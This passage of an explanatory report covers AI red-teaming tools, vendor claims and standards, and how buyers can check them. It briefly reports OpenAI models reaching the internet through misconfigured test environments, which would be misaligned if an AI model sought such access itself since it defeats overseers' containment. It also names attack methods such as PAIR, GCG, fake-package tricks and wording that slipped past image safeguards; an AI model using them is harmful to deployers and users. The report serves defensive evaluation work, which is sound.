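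Each probe tests for one kind of failure, such as repeating training data, writing malware or recommending a software package that doesn't exist. A criminal could register the invented package name and fill the package with malicious code. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counts 33 categories of probe. The threat model is built into the probes, which is convenient because a user can run a scan without deciding who might attack the system or what they would want. However, a general collection of probes won't include tests of the retailer's refund policy.

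Some detectors search the response for a phrase that suggests the attack worked, and others are trained classifiers. The detector for invented packages checks whether a package exists by looking up its name in a public repository. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that detectors that rely on set phrases have serious limitations, because each one catches a single known problem and doesn't generalise to new ones.

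At the end of a run, the user gets a web page that ranks the probes by how often they succeeded. The page can group them under OWASP's headings or under two other lists of risks. Derczynski and colleagues warn that different groupings lead to different overall results, so the same responses can make a model look weaker or stronger depending on the grouping.

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* points out that Garak's web page doesn't let users inspect individual failures. Garak also saves a log of each prompt, response and verdict, but someone who has only the web page can't tell a real failure from a false alarm. NVIDIA distributes Garak free under another open-source licence, Apache 2.0.

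### OpenAI's external testers

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe a method that relies more on people than on software. OpenAI chooses the testers, decides which version of the system they get, gives them instructions and an interface, and then turns their findings into evaluations.

The company's staff usually draw up the first list of areas to test, because they know what the new model can probably do. They pair each area with questions about who could harm whom. The outside experts can then narrow or widen the list. For GPT‑4, OpenAI prioritized fields such as natural sciences and cybersecurity, while for the image generator DALL‑E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and bias.

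The paper is especially useful on which version of a model to test. Testing an early version without safeguards can reveal dangerous abilities in time to address them, but that version is harder to use and some findings will be obsolete by release. A version with most safeguards is closer to the final product, though it may lack the systems that detect and respond to misuse. The released product has all of these protections, but the public is already using it.

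The tester makes the first judgement. A typical record contains the conversation, the type of problem, a risk rating such as low, medium or high, and the reasons for that rating. This produces graded examples rather than an attack success rate. OpenAI has published some details of its red teaming in its models' system cards, but Ahmad and colleagues let whoever runs the exercise decide how much to disclose.

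OpenAI also argues that outside experts make the results more trustworthy by reducing conflicts of interest. Outsiders do have less reason to protect the product, but OpenAI still selects them and controls what they can see.

OpenAI has since broadened its arrangements and now describes three forms of outside work: independent evaluations of the most serious risks, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts. OpenAI says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later red-teamed the released system. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. It also offers recommendations that the company hopes will inform emerging standards.

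Misconfigured environments let OpenAI's models reach the internet during other organisations' cybersecurity tests. OpenAI said afterwards that it would review its approach to such evaluations.

The 2024 paper had no testing product to promote. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo has since put the company in that business.

### Promptfoo

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists Promptfoo among the most widely adopted red-teaming frameworks, along with PyRIT, Garak and Meta's CyberSecEval. A Promptfoo user writes a configuration file that specifies the target, the prompts, the test cases and the conditions a response must meet. Plugins can generate attacks, and automated graders evaluate the responses.

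The threat model therefore comes partly from the user and partly from the plugins. The platform covers risks such as prompt injection, data leaks, jailbreaks and unsafe use of tools. For the retailer, a developer could specify that the chatbot must never call the payment function without a valid order, then have the test run automatically whenever the chatbot's code changes. The file also records the test precisely, so a colleague can rerun it.

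The judge may be a plain rule or an AI model. In a guide for customers moving from its older Evals product to Promptfoo, OpenAI (2026) advises them to validate any AI judge they recreate before relying on it. It also warns that text-similarity scores may differ between the two systems. This is good advice, but customers have to measure the judge's errors themselves.

Promptfoo's code is free, and the company has sold a fuller platform to large businesses. Webster and D'Angelo say in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have used the tool and that teams at over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies rely on it. These figures suggest that developers find the tool practical, but they don't measure how many real failures it finds or misses.

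### Ready-made tests and neutral harnesses

CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources. Eighteen could run tests directly against a target, while the other five could only assist testers, for example by writing prompts. The survey found no documentation of how reliable the tools' AI judges were.

To test refunds with a harness such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, the retailer would have to write the fraud attempts, build a fake order database and program a check of the payment log. This would take much longer than starting a scan with a ready-made test such as Garak, but the result would concern the retailer's actual problem. The users of a harness decide which harms to test for. A badly designed test will still give poor results, though, and the harness's flexibility is of little use to a team that can't write code.

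The two categories overlap in practice. CSET describes Garak as relying on a static dataset and focusing on prompt injection. But Derczynski and colleagues built it for exploration and discovery, and its probes also cover problems such as toxic language and false claims. It also includes an attacking model that adapts to the target's replies. PyRIT falls between the two categories, with a large library of attacks that testers can combine with their own.

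A tool's interface and reports also affect who can use it and what they learn. A graphical interface is easiest for non-programmers but awkward for large amounts of data. A command line is quick for large runs but poorly suited to back-and-forth testing. Code libraries are the most flexible and require the most skill. In reports, a single success rate makes systems easy to compare but hides differences between individual responses. CSET considers this especially risky when an AI judge produced the rate, because the user may be unable to check it outside the tool.

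### What happens when researchers compare scanners

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) tests how much the choice of scanner matters. The researchers work at Fujitsu, which makes none of the tools they compared. They ran Garak, PyRIT, CyberSecEval and Giskard's scanner against four models, with about 5,000 prompts in all, and labelled over 1,000 responses by hand to check the scanners' judges.

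The table shows reported jailbreak success rates, as judged by each scanner. The models are old, but the differences between the scanners are still instructive.

| Scanner | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT‑4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |

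Giskard's attacks on GPT‑4o succeeded 8% of the time, while Garak's succeeded 55% of the time. The ranking of the models also depends on the scanner. Command R was the weakest of the four models according to three scanners, but the second strongest according to PyRIT.

These scanners used different attacks, so they measured different things, and the table can't show which was right. Brokman and colleagues treat Garak's high rates as a sign that its attacks are more effective. Their comparison also puts PyRIT at a disadvantage, because they left out its options for human involvement and Microsoft designed it for testers who build their own attacks.

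Judging errors also made the results harder to interpret. In the worst case, Garak's judge was wrong 37% of the time when detecting successful attacks. One rule-based judge counted the word "unethical" as a refusal when the model was offering to produce unethical content. Another missed a success because its rule required a colon that wasn't there. The AI judges made mistakes too. One identified harmful information in half of a reply but scored the attack as a failure because the other half was a refusal.

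Brokman and colleagues found PyRIT's AI judge the most reliable overall. That finding needs some caution because a few of the margins of error they reported for it are as low as 0.01%, which is hard to reconcile with only about 1,000 labelled responses. PyRIT includes a way to evaluate its judge, which partly addresses CSET's complaint, but users have to run that evaluation themselves.

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) ran 25 of Garak's attack categories against GPT‑5‑mini and two other models, producing about 23,000 pairs of prompts and responses. It then judged the same responses twice, once with Garak's default judges and once with Grok 4.1.

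The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In the category for misleading claims, they differed on 97% of responses, so the reported success rate there depends almost entirely on which judge a team uses.

To find out which judge was better, Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT‑5.2, to judge each case in those 22 categories. Garak's judges matched its verdicts 72% of the time, and Grok matched them 89% of the time. For misleading claims, Garak's judge matched only 2% of the verdicts. Depending on the judge, a reported success rate could rise or fall by as much as 33 percentage points.

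The 72% and 89% figures measure agreement with another AI model, GPT‑5.2, which could be wrong. One of the researchers checked it by labelling 200 responses by hand and agreed with it on 93% of them. This is reassuring, but the sample was small and had only one labeller. The two Fujitsu studies also share authors, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Better judging was fairly cheap. Using Grok as the judge added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $14. It cost $0.15 to replace Garak's judges in just the few categories where Grok helped most, and this raised overall agreement from 72% to about 82%. Replacing all of the judges was slightly worse than replacing 17 of them, because Garak's simple rules were more accurate than Grok in four categories. For example, Garak's rule for spotting text that a model has repeated from its training data agreed with GPT‑5.2 88% of the time, compared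 with 79% for Grok.

*AMT-X* (2026) also criticises PyRIT and Garak for leaving the verdict to a single generic scorer. Brokman and colleagues propose that regulators set a minimum accuracy for judges. A scanner that fell below the minimum for a type of attack would not qualify to test for that type. This seems reasonable, although people would have to keep labelling new examples as models and attacks change.

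### The case for vendor guidance

Vendors know things that outsiders don't because they see how people use AI products, and they often encounter a new kind of failure before anyone has written a benchmark for it. OpenAI's testers of speech in GPT‑4o found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice, which OpenAI had not intended. Nobody would find that with a fixed list of text prompts. Testers of OpenAI's image generators found that they could get sexual content past the safeguards by describing things that merely look similar, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release.

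Vendors also turn research into working tools. According to Derczynski and colleagues, the code that researchers publish with new attacks often needs significant changes before it works on other systems. Garak and PyRIT do much of this adaptation, and a small company can use them without paying for a licence. Releasing the code also lets outsiders criticise it. Fujitsu's researchers could examine the scanners' code and replace Garak's judges only because NVIDIA, Microsoft and the other vendors had published the code.

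Some of the sharpest criticism of AI red teaming comes from inside the industry. Chouldechova and colleagues, who showed how misleading comparisons of attack success rates can be, all work at Microsoft, which makes PyRIT. Majumdar, who thinks AI red teaming has become too narrow, co-wrote the paper that introduced Garak. Microsoft's red team says that benchmarks can't measure harms nobody has defined yet and that its own work will never be complete. Companies probably wouldn't publish such criticism if they only wanted to reassure customers.

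These are good reasons to read vendor guidance, but each has limits. Microsoft's red team had conducted more than 80 operations when it wrote its lessons, but it described only five case studies. Readers can learn only from what the company chooses to share. Honest criticism can also take a long time to change the products. Derczynski and colleagues warned about phrase-matching detectors in 2024, yet in 2026 Erez and colleagues tested a version of Garak in which 82% of the built-in judges were still rule-based.

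### Commercial pressures

Scale AI's 2023 announcement is an unusually clear example of a company describing a need while selling a product to meet it. The company said that AI had no standard for testing and evaluation, and published its own approach to "help set the standard". It also opened early access to its first testing product, which OpenAI was already using for red teaming. According to Scale AI, effective and secure AI would require an offering that combined model evaluation, monitoring and red teaming, which were the same three elements its own approach combined.

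Scale also had close ties to the companies whose models needed testing. It named OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic as customers of its data business, and the White House had announced that Scale would build the platform for the 2023 DEF CON event. Its advice may still have been sound, since monitoring can catch failures that a red team misses, but Scale had no commercial reason to tell customers that a free tool and two good experts would be enough.

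A vendor that sells or promotes protective software has a related incentive. Garak connects to NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for restricting what a model does, so users can compare a model's results with and without the guardrails, which helps them decide whether to install it. But NVIDIA's engineers can see every fixed attack in Garak, and a lower failure rate on those attacks doesn't show that the guardrails would stop others.

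A tool can change owners after it becomes popular, as Promptfoo did. When OpenAI announced the purchase on March 9, 2026, it said it would build Promptfoo's technology into OpenAI Frontier, its platform for companies to create and run AI agents. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). The deal was still subject to closing conditions then, but a notice dated March 16 in Promptfoo's README states that the company has joined OpenAI. In June, OpenAI said it was winding down Evals and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement.

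OpenAI could now supply a business with a model, an agent platform and the software that tests them. It has some reason to make those tests thorough, because customers will blame it if their agents leak data. But it also has a reason to prefer tests that its own products pass, and it owns a tool that many developers use to test its competitors' models.

Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promise to keep it open source and to continue supporting models from a range of providers. The code has an MIT licence, so outsiders can check whether the published tests are easier for OpenAI's models than for others, and they can maintain their own version if OpenAI stops maintaining it. They can't do either with the parts that OpenAI builds into Frontier and keeps private.

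## How to separate a technique from its product framing

Buyers can read the code of an open-source tool, but many products come with little more than a data sheet. In this invented example, a vendor offers the retailer a filter to stop attacks before they reach its chatbot. The data sheet reads: "Adaptive Intent Shield blocks 99% of 5,000 attacks from our Chimera Engine. Security score: 94."

There may be a useful technique behind this. To find out, the retailer can take six steps:

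1. Restate each claim as an experiment, with its target, access, inputs, attempts, judge and way of combining the results.
2. Replace brand names with common ones.
3. Trace the technique to its first publication.
4. Remove composite scores.
5. Ask what result would have counted against the product.
6. Repeat a sample of the test with another tool and another judge.

### Restating the claim

The data sheet omits most of the experiment, so the retailer has to ask the vendor for the rest.

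| Part of the experiment | On the data sheet | The vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Nothing | A bare LLM behind the filter |
| Access | Nothing | Messages typed into a chat |
| Inputs | 5,000 attacks | 100 harmful requests, each pasted into 50 templates |
| Attempts | Nothing | One per prompt |
| Judge | Nothing | The vendor's own AI model |
| Combining the results | 99% and 94 | The judge counted 50 successful attacks; the score's formula is confidential |

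The vendor sent 5,000 prompts once each to a model that isn't the retailer's chatbot, and its own judge counted 50 successes. The vendor hasn't tested refunds or complaint attachments.

According to Carnegie Mellon University (2024), public reports on six industry exercises often described what the testers were looking for in terms as vague as "risks to national security" or "harmful" behaviour. Gray Swan's *7 Deadly Signs of AI Security Snake Oil* lists as its first sign a vendor who talks about frameworks more than about the buyer's system. Gray Swan sells AI security too, but its reasoning is sound because the harm an attack can do depends on the system. Prompt injection can make a coding agent delete a company's code, but a customer-service chatbot may have no access to code.

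### Finding the common name and the first publication

"Chimera Engine" is a template library, software that pastes requests into ready-made text. "Adaptive Intent Shield" is a classifier, a model that sorts incoming messages into allowed and blocked. Knowing these common names, the retailer can look for rival classifiers and see what free template libraries contain.

The common name also makes it easier to find the original research. For example, a "self-evolving attack agent" may be a version of PAIR, which Chao and colleagues published in 2023. In PAIR, an attacking model rewrites a prompt using the target's replies and a judge's verdicts. A "gradient-based" attack is often GCG, which Zou and colleagues also published in 2023.

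The original paper shows what the technique requires. GCG, for instance, needs a model's weights to calculate which text to add to a request. A vendor that offers it against a closed model is probably reusing text calculated on other models, so the customer is getting a fixed list of prompts.

An old technique can still be worth buying if the vendor has made it reliable and easy to run. But the retailer is then paying for engineering, and should compare the price with the cost of setting up a free tool. If the retailer can't find a publication that describes the technique, it may be new, or the vendor may have described an old one too vaguely to recognise.

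### What the 99% leaves out

The vendor sent each prompt only once. If every try had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 50 tries would succeed at least once about 39% of the time.

Real tries aren't independent, but each of the 100 requests went through 50 templates, so the vendor's log can show how many requests succeeded at least once. If all 50 successes were for the same request, the templates together achieved 1% of the harmful goals, and if each was for a different request, they achieved 50%. The vendor could advertise a 99% blocking rate in both cases, because 50 of the 5,000 tries succeeded.

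The log would also show which templates worked. Suppose all 50 successes came from one template. It would have worked on half of the requests, so a criminal who discovered it would get past the filter about half the time. For estimating how the filter would handle new templates, the test amounts to 50 trials, one per template, with one failure. The 95% interval for the share of templates that work would run from less than 0.1% to about 11%. Treating the 5,000 prompts as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 0.7% to 1.3%.

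Large prompt counts can hide similar repetition in real tools. Brokman and colleagues compared four scanners using roughly 5,000 prompts, which came from only about 35 attack types. Over half belonged to a single Garak category.

#### If the judge misses successes

Suppose the vendor's judge misses 40% of successful attacks and makes no false alarms. The 50 successes the judge counted are then 60% of about 83 real ones, so the filter blocked 98.3% of the attacks instead of 99%. This difference raises the chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries from 39% to 57%.

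Some judges miss far more than 40%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 model responses that people had already labelled. One was a classifier built for the task, and the other three were small general-purpose models given short instructions. The last column below follows from Gao's figures.

| Judge | Share of harmful responses it found | Share of all responses it counted as harmful |
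|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 53% |
| Phi‑3.5‑mini | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5‑7B | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5‑3B | 6% | 3% |

A vendor could therefore report a success rate of 3% or 53% for the same responses, depending on which judge it used. Gao didn't tune the instructions for the general-purpose models or test leading commercial ones, so a vendor's judge may well do better. The retailer can't assume this without seeing how the judge's results compare with human labels.

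An automated judge can also make a product look worse than it is by counting failed attacks as successes. If people confirmed only 22% of the vendor's 50 reported successes, the share confirmed in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, only 11 would be real.

#### If the filter blocks honest customers

A filter that blocked every message would stop 100% of attacks. The retailer therefore also needs to know how often the filter blocks harmless messages.

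Suppose the chatbot receives 10,000 messages a day, ten of them attacks. A filter that blocks 99% of attacks and 2% of harmless messages would block about ten attacks and about 200 harmless messages a day. If it blocked only 0.1% of harmless messages, that 200 would fall to about ten.

The retailer could ask the vendor to run the filter on a month of real customer messages, including some that resemble attacks, such as an angry demand for a refund. The vendor has to use the same settings as for the 5,000 attacks. Otherwise, it could report the blocking rate from a strict setting and the false alarms from a lenient one.

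### Removing the score and looking for a possible failure

Suppose the vendor reveals how it calculates the score of 94. The blocking rate counts for 60%, coverage of a published list of risks for 20%, and speed for 20%. The filter scored 99, 100 and 73 on these. A rival with scores of 93, 100 and 91 would also get 94, even though it lets through seven times as many attacks. The retailer should compare the three scores separately instead of relying on the total.

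Next, the retailer should ask what result would have counted against the product. If the vendor trained its filter on the same 50 templates, a bad result was unlikely. A harder test would use templates that the vendor's engineers hadn't seen when they built the filter. Before the test, the retailer and the vendor could agree that the filter fails if attackers achieve more than five of the 100 goals within 50 tries, or if it blocks more than ten honest customers a day.

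A company that sells attacks has the opposite incentive, since more findings make its product look better. The retailer could check for false findings by running the company's tool on a copy of the chatbot that can't make payments. If the tool reports that it obtained a refund, its judge has wrongly counted the chatbot's promise of a refund as a payment.

### Repeating a sample

Instead of repeating the whole test, the retailer could run a few hundred of the vendor's prompts and a similar number from another tool, such as Garak or PyRIT, against a test copy of its own chatbot. If the filter blocks nearly all of the vendor's prompts but far fewer of the other tool's, it may have learned to recognise the vendor's templates.

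A second judge, preferably from another developer, should then assess the same responses. Sometimes its results will largely confirm the first judge's. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* had GPT‑4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 grade about 3,150 responses in ten languages. GPT‑4o marked 13.3% as unsafe and Claude 15.2%.

That 1.9-point difference is small when about one response in seven is unsafe, but it would nearly triple the hypothetical vendor's 1% failure rate, so low failure rates need especially careful checking.

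People should read the responses where the judges disagree, along with a random sample of those where they agree. A random sample alone could miss the attacks that the vendor's judge wrongly counted as blocked. If there were 33 of these among the 4,950 it counted as blocked, a random sample of 300 would have about a 13% chance of including none of them. Running a second judge over all 4,950 would give people a list of disagreements, which would be much better to read than a random sample alone.

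The retailer could also ask the vendor to try its judge on JudgeStressTest, a set of responses released with *A Coin Flip for Safety*. A poor result would be a useful warning, but the set can't show how often the judge errs in normal use because its responses were chosen to be difficult.

### OWASP's criteria for buyers

OWASP (2026) published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, a guide for buyers, on February 4. OWASP's web page for the guide credits the OWASP GenAI Security Project and names no individual authors.

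The guide has separate criteria for simple and advanced systems. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026), the simple ones include customer-facing chatbots, workplace assistants and systems that look up company documents before answering. Vendors should be able to test these by holding long conversations in which testers pose as different kinds of people, and by attacking the document search. They should also repeat their attempts.

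Advanced systems include agents that use tools and groups of agents that work together. The guide's criteria for these include testing whether an ordinary user's agent can access an administrator's tools. Vendors must also test an agent's memory across sessions.

Help Net Security lists several signs of a good vendor: reproducible multi-turn tests, custom work that produces new findings, people who verify the serious ones, and reports that explain how a failure would affect the business. Bad signs include selling a stock collection of jailbreaks as original work, promising one-click testing or complete coverage, and checking only the text output of a model that can also take actions. OWASP also warns buyers about scores that the vendor can't explain or reproduce.

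The invented vendor shows several of these bad signs. It gave a template library an impressive name, kept the formula for its score confidential and tested only single messages. But a buyer who doesn't know the public libraries could easily mistake stock prompts for new ones, so the guide works best alongside a search for the technique's origin.

The guide also covers practical questions that a data sheet may leave out. A buyer should ask how long the vendor keeps prompts and responses, who can see them, whether outside model providers receive them, and whether the software can run on the buyer's own servers. Logs should be detailed enough to replay a multi-step attack exactly.

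Help Net Security lists examples of the guide's metrics, including jailbreak success, bypassed safeguards, invented answers and the severity of leaks. None measures how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests. A retailer that chose a filter using only those metrics could get one that blocks many customers' harmless requests.

#### Criticism of the guide

The German security company usd, which sells penetration tests, reviewed OWASP's guide to evaluating AI red-teaming vendors in *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026). It called the guide solid but said that it divides systems too broadly into simple and advanced, gives automated tools too much prominence, and neglects the websites, apps and other software around the AI.

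Although all three complaints favour the kind of work usd sells, the retailer's chatbot shows that the first is fair. Customer-facing chatbots are classed as simple systems, but this one can also use a tool to pay refunds. A retailer that used only the criteria for simple systems could overlook the most expensive failure. It would do better to list what the chatbot can read and do, then use whichever criteria apply.

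Who supports the project behind the guide also matters. OWASP's February 2026 newsletter describes the project as a volunteer effort and also invites submissions for a catalogue of red-teaming products. In March, OWASP welcomed new sponsors including F5, Fujitsu, NeuralTrust and Straiker, all of which work on AI security products or services. Fujitsu, NeuralTrust and Straiker said they also contribute to OWASP's work.

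None of this shows that a sponsor wrote or changed the vendor criteria. But some contributors have a commercial interest in what buyers look for, and they may also know the most about how these products fail. According to the same announcement, Fujitsu is developing its own LLM vulnerability scanner, which readers should keep in mind when the company's researchers criticise Garak.

### When the attack library is secret

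The procedure is harder to apply to a secret attack library. Suppose another vendor offers to test the retailer's chatbot with 3,000 unpublished attacks. The retailer can't trace attacks it hasn't seen or run them through another tool. The only term it can substitute for the brand name is "attack library", which doesn't help much.

The vendor has good reasons not to publish the attacks. Developers could train their models on them, as they can with attacks from public competitions, and the library would soon be outdated. Criminals could also copy any attacks that still worked. Secrecy therefore helps make the technique useful, but it would equally hide the copying if a vendor had taken its library from the internet.

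*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends that AI red teams share their tools openly. It argues that open-source attack tools have consistently favoured defenders in conventional security because they let people fix weaknesses before release, even though criminals can use the same tools.

This is a stronger argument for publishing tools than for publishing every new attack prompt. A software company can often fix a security hole with a specific patch, but training a model to refuse one prompt may leave many similar prompts working. A vendor could publish the software that runs its attacks and the rules for its judge, but keep recent prompts private.

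#### Testing a library without publishing it

The retailer can use a positive control to test the library without seeing inside it. It could make several copies of the chatbot, plant a weakness in some of them, and not tell the vendor which. The vendor would test every copy with its library, and the retailer would test them with a free tool under the same limit on attempts. If the library found planted weaknesses that the free tool missed, without reporting failures in the sound copies, that would be good evidence that it adds something to the free tool. The main limitation is that planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones.

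The retailer should also insist on full transcripts of any successful attacks on its own chatbot, which it needs to fix the flaws they exposed. It can agree to keep the transcripts confidential and still search for the prompts in public collections. An exact match would suggest that the vendor is selling stock material, but a search could miss a public prompt the vendor had reworded.

For the rest of the library, the vendor could let an outside reviewer read everything under a confidentiality agreement and publish only totals, such as how many distinct techniques it contains, what share were already public and the judge's error rates. Gao made a similar compromise by releasing code and overall results without redistributing the harmful text. Other researchers can still repeat that work because the text came from a public dataset, but readers of the outside reviewer's report would have to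 trust the reviewer.

Delayed publication would reduce the need to trust the vendor. Before a test, the vendor could publish a cryptographic hash of its attack library, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the files. A year later it could release the attacks, and anyone could check them against the hash to confirm that the vendor hadn't changed the library after seeing the results. The check wouldn't prove that the attacks were any good, and the vendor might have to hold back those that still worked.

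The vendor's attacks may not stay secret for long. If the retailer's chatbot runs on a developer's servers, each test sends the attacks to that developer, which may record them. A library that was new in January could be much less effective by December, so the retailer should ask how many of the attacks the vendor added recently and how many still work on current models.

Secrecy causes the most trouble when one company sells both the attack library and the filter. Outsiders can't tell whether the company built and tested the filter with the same attacks. Before buying the filter, the retailer should have someone other than the seller attack it.

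## What independent standards say about red teaming

No formal standard for AI red teaming exists, so the retailer cannot name one in a contract and leave the details to the experts who agreed on it. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) began work on a red-teaming document in April 2025 but had not published it by late August 2026. For now, buyers have a general specification on testing AI, several government documents and a manual written by volunteers. These differ in who agreed on them and in what happens to a company that ignores them.

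### Kinds of document

| Kind | Who agrees it | What force it has | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal standard | National standards bodies, by vote | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it | ETSI EN 304 223, on AI cybersecurity |
| Technical specification | Members of the responsible committee, by an easier vote | Also voluntary, and more provisional | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, on testing AI |
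| Government guidance | One agency, often after public comment | Voluntary | NIST AI 600-1, on the risks of generative AI |
| Community guide | The volunteers who write it | None, beyond its usefulness | OWASP's red-teaming manual |
| Code of practice | Its drafters, then the companies that sign it | Signatories commit to follow it, sometimes to show that they comply with a law | The EU's code for general-purpose AI |
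| Certification scheme | The scheme's owner, who sets rules for certifiers | Voluntary, but customers may insist on a certificate | Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI |

An ISO standard needs approval from two-thirds of the national bodies taking part in the committee, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. A technical specification needs only the two-thirds approval. ISO uses technical specifications when a subject is still developing or members can't yet agree on a full standard.

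In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An assessor can check whether a company has met a requirement, but the company can reject a recommendation without failing. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) contains both requirements and guidance. The scope of the planned Part 7, on red teaming, mentions only guidance.

Unlike voluntary standards, the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. They can show compliance by signing the EU's code of practice or by other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The testing requirement already applies to a few large companies, but ISO's guidance on how to do the testing is still in preparation.

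### What "aligned with NIST and OWASP" means

Suppose the vendor from the previous section adds "Aligned with NIST and OWASP" to its data sheet. The claim probably rests on a mapping, a table that links the product's tests to the headings of an outside document. One row might link the vendor's attachment test to OWASP's entry on prompt injection. That row could be accurate even if the vendor tried the attack only once, used a judge that misses most successful attacks, or never ran the test.

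A mapping can still save the retailer time by showing which subjects the vendor has thought about and, where a row is empty, which ones the product has no test for. But a vendor can publish a mapping without anyone checking whether the tests are any good.

In a conformity assessment, an assessor starts with a requirement, such as "the operator shall test the system before deployment", looks for evidence, such as a dated record of tests on the September release, and decides whether the evidence shows that the requirement was met. A company can assess itself, a customer can assess its supplier, or an independent certifier can do the assessment and issue a certificate.

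Neither NIST AI 600-1 nor OWASP's manual has a certification scheme. NIST's document is voluntary guidance, and OWASP offers the material on its website without warranty of accuracy. "Aligned with NIST and OWASP" therefore can't mean an outside body certified the product against either. The retailer should ask which documents and versions the vendor means, which tests it ran under each heading, what they found, and whether anyone outside the company checked.

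Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023 that covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, staff roles, suppliers and internal audits. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* recommends building red teaming into such a management system. Test procedures would come under the standard's operations heading, success rates under performance evaluation, and fixes under improvement. Many companies already run similar systems for information security, so they could reuse the audit calendars and document controls from those.

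The paper describes the result as "certification-grade evidence", which is true in a limited sense. A certifier could confirm that the retailer has a red-teaming procedure, follows it and deals with the findings. But the certificate would cover the retailer's management and wouldn't show that the chatbot resists attacks. Even a weak red team could help the retailer earn it by keeping excellent records.

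It is less clear whether a company can be certified against TS 42119-2. An assessor could check the company's work against the specification's requirements, but there may be no recognised scheme for doing so. One online shop that sells the specification lists two certification companies under the heading "Get Certified". It labels these as sponsored listings, so they don't establish that either company certifies AI testing against this document.

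### The main documents

The table lists the documents that a buyer is most likely to find in a vendor's mapping or a contract.

| Document | Date and status | What it asks of red teaming | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published November 2025 | Choose and document tests according to risk; no heading on red teaming | How to run an adversarial exercise |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Begun April 2025; unpublished in August 2026 | Planned guidance on objectives, methods and reports | Its actual text |
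| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | In preparation; a working group had a draft by June 2026 | Use red teaming as one method of assessing text-generating systems | Details that depend on part 7 |
| NIST AI 600-1 | July 2024; voluntary guidance | Choose suitable testers and analyse findings before acting on them | Attempt budgets and pass marks |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, out for comment in early 2026 | Little directly, because it covers automated benchmarks | How human testers should adapt their attacks |
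| NIST's outline on testing and evaluation | 2025; intended as a proposal to ISO and IEC | Use terms consistently and choose methods to suit the objective | Detailed rules for any method |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard, published around the start of 2026 | Test security before release and before deployment | Which attacks to use and how many |
| EU code of practice, Appendix 3 | July 2025; voluntary | Make model evaluations valid and reproducible | How many attempts are enough |
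| Japan's red-teaming guide | 2024, revised 2025; voluntary guidance | Plan risk and attack scenarios, carry them out and follow up repairs | What failure rate is acceptable |
| Singapore's starter kit | Government guidance, in use by July 2026 | Test LLM applications, including with adversarial prompts | What failure rate is acceptable |
| OWASP's manual | October 2026; community guide | Work through eight phases from planning to repairs | Who checks that a team followed it |

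#### ISO and IEC

The ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of general software testing standards existed before anyone adapted it to modern AI. *AI at work* (2021) describes a 2020 report in that series on testing AI-based systems. TS 42119-2, written jointly by ISO and IEC's committees for software engineering and for AI, now explains how to apply the series to AI.

Under the specification, a team first lists what could go wrong, then picks tests that suit those risks. The tests can cover the data, the model or the whole system. For the retailer, one risk might be that the order database contains old addresses, which would call for a test of data quality. Another might be that customers' questions change over time and the model's answers get worse, a problem called concept drift.

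None of the specification's headings covers red teaming. But ISO/IEC note that the 29119 test processes apply to both scripted and unscripted testing, so a tester who improvises attacks on the refund function could still use them. Those processes, and the series' templates for test records, would help the retailer keep track of the exercise, but not decide how many attacks to try or whether to trust the judge.

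For red teaming, the specification's introduction refers readers to part 7, which buyers can't use yet. In March 2026, the Serbian standards institute's catalogue still listed part 7 at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project. On August 28, the German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, still gave it the number of an approved work item. Drafts may well be circulating among committee members. The introduction describes parts 3, 7 and 8 in the present tense, so a reader could easily assume that all of them were available in November 2025.

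The scope of part 7 includes terminology, risks, objectives, attack vectors (the routes an attacker can take), planning, execution, reporting and the place of red teaming in a system's life cycle. It applies to every type of AI system and follows the 29119 processes where appropriate. If the final text gives only guidance, as the scope suggests, a company still won't be able to claim that it conforms to a set of red-teaming requirements.

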